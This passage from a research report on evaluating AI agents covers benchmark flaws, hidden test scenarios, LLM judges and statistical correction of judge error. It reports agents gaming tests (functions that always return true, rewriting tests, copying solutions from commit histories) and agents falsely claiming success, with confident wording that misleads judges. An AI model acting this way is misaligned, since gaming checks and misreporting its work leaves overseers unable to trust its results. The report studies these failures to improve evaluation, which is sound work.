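Better tests could in principle catch the last two, so some of the gap comes from weak tests and some from qualities that tests of behaviour don't measure. The mix changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more core failures among its passing changes. More of Claude 4 Opus's failed attempts failed only on code quality, which is mainly where Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

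The gap may also be growing, but the evidence is too weak to plan around. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but that result was weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR included only models that had led the field when they were released.

Some of the study's other limits favoured the agents, and others disadvantaged them. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run continuous integration, although they knew the changes had passed tests. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. They may also have recognised some of the human changes. The tasks were small, with about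 17 changed lines in the average human solution. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. FrontierCode comes closest. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and decided which flaws would stop them from merging a solution to each one. A solution with any of those flaws scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for tests, style and other qualities. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

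In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new logging function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program printed the right text, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, and the maintainer had made this grounds for rejection.

These scores can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because Lu and colleagues chose hard tasks and didn't have maintainers compare the models' changes with human ones. Cognition also sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. It has since revised the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists results only from the new version.

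### Good work that fails

Tests can also reject a sound solution. Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to the remaining unsolved tasks put the invalid share at about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

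OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports many more faults in the benchmark, which the company had helped create. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution might not share. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. A task for the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but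 the original human change had fixed three, and the tests covered all three.

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, found 249. The faults again included strict tests and missing requirements, along with misleading descriptions and tests that passed incomplete work. The engineers named incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

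| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 that no leading system solved | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | about 82 | at least 16% |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that were hard for o3, so it isn't comparable with Epoch's 5–10%. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, which is still well above Epoch's range. That share is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. The choice of tasks explains some of the difference, but OpenAI's reviewers also found faults in a larger share of the tasks they examined (59% compared with 35%), even though Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard. OpenAI had six engineers review each task, which made it more likely that someone would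 spot an unfair test.

METR's maintainers, by contrast, looked at failed changes from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, and a change that fails such a test can still be bad.

An unfair test can also reward an agent for what it remembers rather than how well it solves the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A team that reuses tests from its own past changes faces a similar problem if the agent can look up the old solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding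 test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' commit histories.

Before relying on a set of tests, a team can run them on two specially written solutions. FrontierCode's task authors write a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, which should fail, and a correct one that differs from the original, which should pass. If the correct one fails because the tests expect a different name, the team can put that name in the task description or test the behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on it.

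### Scenarios the agent never sees

Some teams replace code review entirely with executable checks. The most detailed first-hand account is McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). McCarthy, chief technology officer of the security software company StrongDM, describes the work of a team of three he set up in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code.

The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agent took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true". It could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user sets out to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges whether each run through a scenario would have satisfied the user. The team calls the share of satisfactory runs "satisfaction" and uses it instead of a pass or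 fail, partly because much of its software contains language models and doesn't behave the same way each time.

StrongDM's software works with services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would exceed their limits, and some failures would be dangerous to try, so the team built working copies of six services. Coding agents built the copies from the services' public documentation, according to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), an account by a programmer who visited the team in October 2025. One of the engineers later added that the copies had to work with the services' most widely used client libraries.

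McCarthy's account doesn't give any satisfaction scores, the number of defects or incidents after release, or how often the judge agreed with a person. It shows that a small team can build software this way, but not how good the software is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the copy of the service on which the test ran, which makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible person. If a service's documentation is wrong, the agents may also build the same error into both the software and the copy, and every scenario will pass.

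Holding scenarios back also works less well the more often the agent learns the results. StrongDM says its agents keep revising until the software converges, so they may fit the software to the scenarios even if they never read the scenarios themselves. A team can limit this by keeping a second set of scenarios for a final check and never reporting those results to the agent. The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs, because a thousand runs through 50 scenarios still cover only 50 situations.

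The method can be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on language models has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month and says the approach interests him far less at that price.

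## Using a language model as the judge

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the task, the standard to apply and the work to assess. The judge replies with a verdict, usually in a fixed format that a program can read. A shop might give the judge a customer's message, the refund policy and an agent's draft reply, and ask whether the reply promises anything the policy doesn't allow. A test would struggle to check that because there are so many ways to word a promise.

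The judge produces its verdict the way it produces any other text, by continuing the prompt. Anything in the prompt can therefore affect the verdict, including things unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first.

### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of judge designs, describes three ways to use a model as a judge: have it score one output, compare two outputs, or go through a checklist.

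Comparing two replies is often the easiest task for a judge, and it suits a team that wants to know which of two versions of an agent writes better replies. But a comparison doesn't show whether a reply is good enough to send, because both replies may be bad. To decide that, the judge has to score that single reply or, better, check it against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria.

A team can also give the judge a reference answer, a solution known to be right. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reference answers and rubrics help a judge assess an agent's use of tools. The benchmark has 3,808 tasks from fields such as IT support. Each comes with 8 to 19 tools and has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions word the request more vaguely but have the same correct solution.

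Five models planned the tool calls for a set of requests. Six judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls, and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program scored the same plans by comparing them with the known solution. A judge's agreement with the program was 100% minus the average difference between their marks.

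Verma and colleagues report that all six judges scored between 77% and 82% on hard tasks without a reference, though their full results range from 69.0% on plans by the weakest model to 84.6% on plans by Llama 3.3 70B. But on any one model's plans, the best and worst judges were at most 4.3 points apart, so paying for a larger judge would have gained little.

On this measure, which differs from ordinary accuracy, a judge whose marks were unrelated to the program's would still score about 50%. The program checks for the original solution even when the request has become vague, so a judge that accepts another sensible reading scores lower. One person checked 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks overall, but with only 82.5% of those for arguments, where the program penalised harmless extras. The program's marking may therefore account for part of the ceiling on judges'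 scores.

Seeing the correct solution helped some judges, but it lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too closely and marked down plans that did the same things in another valid order. But Gemini's agreement hardly changed when the reference came from an unrelated task, so having any reference in the prompt may have changed how it marked.

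When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, giving it separate instructions for each criterion instead of a general request to assess the plan raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another judge and another planning model, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 on hard ones. In both tests, the judge also had the reference. A rubric is still worth trying first because it takes almost no effort, but a team has to measure the gain on its own work.

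A reference answer is most useful when only one answer is right, such as the amount of a refund. In that case, a program can often do the comparison. When several solutions are acceptable, telling the judge what any solution must achieve is safer than giving it a reference answer.

### The final output or the whole record

Some faults don't show in the final output. If an agent pays a refund without checking whether the customer is entitled to one, its reply may be identical to that of an agent that did check.

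Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a language model as a judge on a simulated support desk. He took 100 correct runs and made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step in each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed exactly the same. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

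The same model flagged all 200 when it saw every step and was told to check each one, and it raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. But it rarely checked the reply itself. Mohammadi had inserted one of four invented promises into some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A team that cares about both the steps and the reply should probably ask the judge about each separately. The test was small and artificial, and real agents make messier mistakes.

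Long records take more computing to read, and a judge may not use everything in them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classified the mistakes judges made when assessing agents that operate a phone. Some judges relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence that the agent had finished the task. Others rejected work because the result, such as an item deleted from a database, never appeared on screen. Judges also accepted runs in which the agent had done only half the task or had ignored a requirement such as "cheapest".

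### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that can use tools is itself an agent, and it doesn't have to rely on the record. It can open the file that the agent under review says it edited, query the database or look up a date.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. They replayed each agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the result. They scored the judges by F1, which is high only if a judge accepts most of the good attempts and few bad ones.

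| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek, and smallest for databases, at 2 and 6. Tools don't always make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro did better without them than GPT-5-mini did with them. Letting the judge take more steps improved the results, while more reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 76.0 with medium reasoning but fell to 73.8 with high reasoning.

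Judges with tools did much better in earlier tests. Yu cites one on 55 programming tasks in which a judge with tools differed from the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary judge. *AJ-Bench* covers more kinds of work and gives a better idea of what to expect.

Inspecting the result takes more work than reading about it, and a judge with write access to a live system could change what it is supposed to check. Giving the judge a copy or read-only access is safer. If the judge keeps running the same query, the team can turn that query into an executable check and use the judge only for the remaining checks.

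### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour one because it comes first or second. The usual test is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and check whether it picks the same answer.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 general-purpose models this way on 650 questions with six answers each. Even the best, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory judgments in nearly a quarter of the hard cases, where one model had written all six answers and they were close in quality. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on these as on answers from models of very different ability. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary randomness, which the measure doesn't separate from a preference for one position.

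A judge that compares two outputs can contradict itself when their order is swapped. The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree, which doubles the number of judge calls. Contradictions also fell by 16.1% when the judge first wrote a rubric for the question, and by up to 15% with a panel of judges. A judge that assesses one output at a time doesn't have this problem.

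Asking a judge again with the answers in the same order doesn't help. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench, from 2023, contains people's preferences between chatbot answers. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. For 16 of the judges, the researchers measured how well a judge agreed with itself when asked again and how strongly it favoured the answer in one position.

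High repeatability doesn't make a judge useful, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favored one position about 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often.

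A judge may also overlook a certain kind of bug every time, in which case a majority vote among repeated runs won't correct the mistake. When Mohammadi took the majority of three runs of the step-checking judge, he found no measurable improvement.

Norman and colleagues also warn that a high rate of agreement with people can be misleading, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

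κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if the three possible verdicts (first, second or tie) were equally likely. The percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

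A judge's performance on one benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th of 21 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models to make them comparable, so those models may do better in normal use.

### Length

Judges used to clearly prefer longer answers, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough. This may no longer be a serious problem in pairwise comparisons of text. For all 21 of Norman's judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. That is surprisingly low, since even a fair judge would prefer longer answers when they are better. The result comes from one prompt on one benchmark, and a different rubric could bring the preference back, especially one that only lists things to include.

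Length may matter more when a judge reads what an agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. When judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to other software, they tended to take long, complex sequences as a sign of success, even if no call had changed anything. Telling the judges that a task requiring a change can't succeed through read-only calls helped GPT-4o but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse. A script that checks for the required change would be more dependable than either model.

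### Preference for its own family

Judges tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, therefore compared how a judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

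Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the judges' bias toward their own work. They may have favoured it without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research that links this preference to predictability. A language model can easily predict text like its own, and judges tend to rate predictable text more highly.

If so, judges should also prefer answers from closely related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found signs of this among models based on Qwen, where nine of twelve pairings of different models showed a positive bias. GPT-4o had relatively little preference for its own answers.

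How much a model favours its own work depends on what it is judging. When GPT-5.4 judged the order of tool calls in *AgentJudgeBench*, its bias was 0.172 in favour of its own calls and at most 0.008 in favour of other models' calls, on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma and colleagues noticed this only afterwards and could not establish the cause.

Rubrics don't stop a judge from favoring related models, since earlier work cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found this preference even with fully objective criteria. The obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent. This matters most when comparing agents built on different models, because the judge's bias toward one of them could decide a close comparison.

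### Leniency towards bad work

When a judge decides whether work ships, its most damaging error is to pass work that should fail. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured this error using feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Fourteen models each wrote feedback to help the students find their mistakes, and the same fourteen then judged all of it. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. One model's feedback had already been checked, and checking the other five took an estimated 200 hours.

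Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, such as wrong corrections or comments on code that wasn't there. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which hid the problem. A judge exactly at those two limits would sort 1,000 pieces of feedback as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 925 valid | 888 | 37 |
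| 75 invalid | 56 | 19 |

The judge is right 907 times out of 1,000, or 90.7%, while accepting everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time. Two thirds of the judge's rejections are mistakes, and about 6% of the feedback it accepts is bad, compared with 7.5% of all the feedback.

Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness. A likely reason is that a judge can easily accept plausible feedback, but to reject it, the judge has to find a specific objection by working through the student's code, the assignment and the failed tests.

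Stricter judges make the opposite mistake and reject good work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. In the example above, it would catch 40 of the 75 bad pieces and reject 150 good ones. Spotify's engineers had a similar complaint about the judge they removed.

Combining all fourteen judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges objected to caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. A team that knows a judge's error rates can correct its estimate of how much work is good, but the correction doesn't identify which pieces are bad.

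The prompt can make leniency worse. *AgentJudgeBench* prompted judges without a reference to start from full marks. Starting from half marks instead raised agreement on hard tasks by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planning models, whose plans contained the most mistakes. For the other three models, it raised agreement by no more than 1 point.

The numbers from *Beyond Consensus* come from one task and from models released by mid-2025, so they may not describe current judges. Not all judges are lenient. In Mohammadi's test, a smaller model told to check each step flagged all 100 correct runs. But other studies do find leniency, including one by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the agents' AI reviewer was milder than the human experts.

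### Persuasion by the agent's own account

An agent usually ends with a report of what it has done, and a false report may mislead a judge that reads it. Advani tested five judges on customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a simulated database. In some conversations, the agent told the customer that a refund or booking had gone through when the database showed it hadn't.

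He used AUROC to measure how well each judge could tell these false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64. No judge scored above 0.64 even when given a checklist, step-by-step instructions, or the exact task requirements.

The agent's wording had a large effect on the judges' ratings. When the agent failed but claimed success, three of the judges rated the conversation 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than when it admitted failure. In a small follow-up test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

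Removing the agent's last message, its summary, raised Sonnet's score from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52. These gains are modest, but the summary is easy to leave out. Hiding everything the agent had written gave mixed results.

Advani recommends instead a simple statistical classifier trained on the words in conversations with known outcomes. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. He also reports that when each method flagged a tenth of all conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. His figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this flaw. But the classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.7 or slightly below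 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It also depends on the agent's words, so an agent could learn to get around it.

### What a separate evaluator adds

The same conversations show that agents' assessments of their own work can be unreliable. The eight models failed in 1,730 of the 9,876 conversations. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in almost half of their failures. Across all tasks, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often explained why the action should have worked without checking that it had.

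In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The reason may be that the customer can tell the agent the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is a single domain and may differ from the others in other ways.

A separate judge doesn't start from the agent's conclusion that the job is done, and it can be given different instructions. Spotify's judge, for example, caught work that nobody had asked for. But a second model that reads the same conversation may accept the same false claim. Advani's judges were all separate from the agents and still did little better than guessing. The larger gains in *AJ-Bench* came from letting the judge check the work itself. An agent can do some of this checking too, for example by rereading the database after a change, but somebody then has to make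 sure that it does.

### Where judges do as well as people

People are far from perfect judges too. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted model judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because human agreement was only 63% and 66% in two widely used preference datasets that Feng and colleagues cite. On Feng and colleagues' own consistency test, people contradicted themselves in about a third of the complex cases, more often than the best models did.

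The best judges also do well on some questions with objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, where the judge chooses between two answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct one in 95.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.4%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Evidence from older judges can therefore be too pessimistic, although JudgeBench doesn't test how well a judge assesses a single answer.

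Model judges are also much faster than people. Feng's human participants needed 7.3 minutes for an easy comparison and 10.4 for a hard one, while Advani reports that a call to a judge takes about four seconds. At that speed, a team can check every reply instead of a small sample.

A language model's verdicts are more dependable across many outputs than on a single one. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading judges score the work of 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on individual outputs (0.72), and least on the best work. Even close agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, since they can share the same mistakes. Still, a judge that is reliable enough to compare two agents' replies over several hundred cases may be too unreliable to decide whether a particular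 reply should go out.

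## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them

A team can compare a judge's verdicts with human labels for some of the same work, then use the errors it finds to correct the judge's pass rate. Whether this is worth doing depends on how good the judge is. If the judge is lenient, the human labels alone are often more useful.

Suppose that the company whose agent proposes 1,000 changes a month, 800 of them good, installs a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. (In Jain and colleagues' study, most judges passed more than 96% of the good feedback and caught less than 25% of the bad.)

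| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 800 good changes | 768 | 32 |
| 200 bad changes | 150 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 918 | 82 |

The company sees only the bottom row. The judge passes 91.8% of the changes although only 80% are good, and 16.3% of the changes it passes are bad.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. The team samples at random from everything the judge assessed. A sample of shipped work shows how much bad work got through, but the good changes that the judge blocked are all among the rejects.
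2. It takes a larger share of the rejects, because there are few of them. Here it might take 100 of the 918 passes and 41 of the 82 rejects. A plain random sample of 141 changes would contain only about 12 rejects.
3. Someone removes the judge's verdicts and the agent's own summaries and shuffles the changes. People then label each one good or bad, using the same criteria as the judge.
4. The team weights each label by the number of changes it stands for, which is 9.18 for a pass and 2 for a reject.

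Suppose people find 84 good changes among the 100 passes and 16 among the 41 rejects. Weighting these counts gives about 771 good and 147 bad changes that the judge passed, and 32 good and 50 bad ones that it rejected. Sensitivity is 771/803, or 96%, and specificity is 50/197, or 25%. Without the weights, specificity would be 25/41, or 61%, making the judge look far stricter than it is. In this example, oversampling the rejects lets us estimate specificity to within about 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for the same number of labels drawn at random.

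A team that has used a set of labels to improve the judge's prompt needs different labels to measure how good the improved judge is. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of bias in language models, used an automatic labeller to sort responses into fair, unfair and unclassifiable. The researchers first measured one of its agreement rates on the same responses they had used to adjust it, and described the result as optimistic. They later compared the labeller with blind human labels on 120 responses. It matched the human label on 104 responses, but it recognised only 18 of the 25 with a human label of fair.

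The labels also have to come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The company's judge agrees with a careful reviewer on 818 of the 1,000 changes, or 81.8%, which is only slightly more than the 80% it would get by passing every change.

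Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, makes this easier to see. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with quality, it would still pass a good change with probability 0.918 × 0.80 and fail a bad one with probability 0.082 × 0.20. Together these give a chance agreement of 0.751, so

κ = (0.818 − 0.751) / (1 − 0.751) = 0.27

Raw agreement also changes with the quality of the agent's work, even if the judge stays exactly the same.

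| Share of changes that are good | Judge's pass rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.6% | 67.6% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 91.8% | 81.8% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 0.25 |

A team that saw agreement rise from 67.6% to 88.9% might conclude that its judge had improved, when in fact the agent had. Kappa varies much less here, but it combines the two kinds of error into one number, so a team choosing between judges needs both error rates. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.65 would have the same kappa on the company's changes as the company's judge, 0.27. It would block 240 good changes and release 70 bad ones, while the company's judge blocks 32 good changes and releases 150 bad ones.

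A judge with high agreement can also rank agents wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate the share of good work by as much as 1 − r. It may overrate one agent and underrate another, so without further assumptions its ranking of two agents is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points.

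### Correcting the pass rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let p be the share of work that the judge passes and θ the share that is really good. The work that passes consists of good work that the judge passed correctly and bad work that it passed by mistake:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

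Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = 1 − specificity + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, this is (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.21 = 0.80, which is the true share.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. It is also the number of points the pass rate moves when the true share of good changes moves by one point. With a J of 0.21, if the share of good changes drops from 80% to 60%, the pass rate falls by only 4.2 points, to 87.6%, and more than a third of what the judge passes is bad. On a chart of monthly pass rates, this could look like a slightly poor month.

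The correction recovers the 60%, but dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the pass rate almost five times as large. With 1,000 judged changes, sampling error in the pass rate is about 1.7 points either way, which becomes about 8 points after the correction.

Uncertainty about specificity is a bigger problem. A random sample of 100 changes contains only about 20 bad ones. If the judge catches five of them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. With those two values, the formula puts the true share of good work at 40% or 90%, so 20 bad examples are too few for the company to tell whether most of its agent's work is good.

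Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate, which takes both sources of error into account:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, n is the number of judged items, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good items. With 1,000 judged changes and labels for 100 randomly chosen changes, the company's estimate would be 80%, give or take 26 points. Labelling the best mix, about 64 good changes and 36 bad ones, would reduce the margin only to 24 points.

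The same error rates can also turn a claim about quality into a limit on what the judge may flag. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a team that wants to show that fewer than a share α of outputs are bad compares the judge's failure rate with a shifted threshold:

α′ = false alarm rate + (share of bad work caught − false alarm rate) × α

The company could claim that fewer than 10% of its changes are bad only if its judge failed fewer than 6.1% of them (0.04 + 0.21 × 0.10). The judge now fails 8.2%, so halving the share of bad changes would lower the number it fails only from 82 to 61 in 1,000.

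### Using the human labels directly

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if the labels come from a random sample of this month's changes, they also give a direct estimate of the share that are good. In the example, people would find about 80 good changes out of 100, or 80% give or take 8 points, without using the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Even with an unlimited supply of judged work, the company's corrected estimate has almost ten times the variance of the plain human estimate, so it would need almost ten times as many labels to be as precise. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to help, and just above that level it helps only when roughly half the work is good. At 90%, it helps when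 between 17% and 83% of the work is good. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two kinds of evidence. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the work and subtracts the amount by which the judge was too generous on the labelled sample:

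estimate = judge's pass rate on all the work − (judge's pass rate on the sample − share of the sample that people called good)

If the judge passes 92 of the 100 labelled changes and people call 80 good, the judge's pass rate is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting 12 points from its 91.8% pass rate gives an estimate of 79.8%. The team doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

When the judge is poor, subtracting its errors adds more noise than the extra data removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

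estimate = share of the sample that people called good + λ × (judge's pass rate on all the work − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the company, the best value is about 0.41. With labels for 100 randomly chosen changes and only the judge's assessments for 1,000 others, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% margin around 80% |
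|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 26 points |
| PPI | 8.2 points |
| PPI++ | 7.5 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Even so, a thousand verdicts from this judge narrow the margin of error by only 0.3 points.

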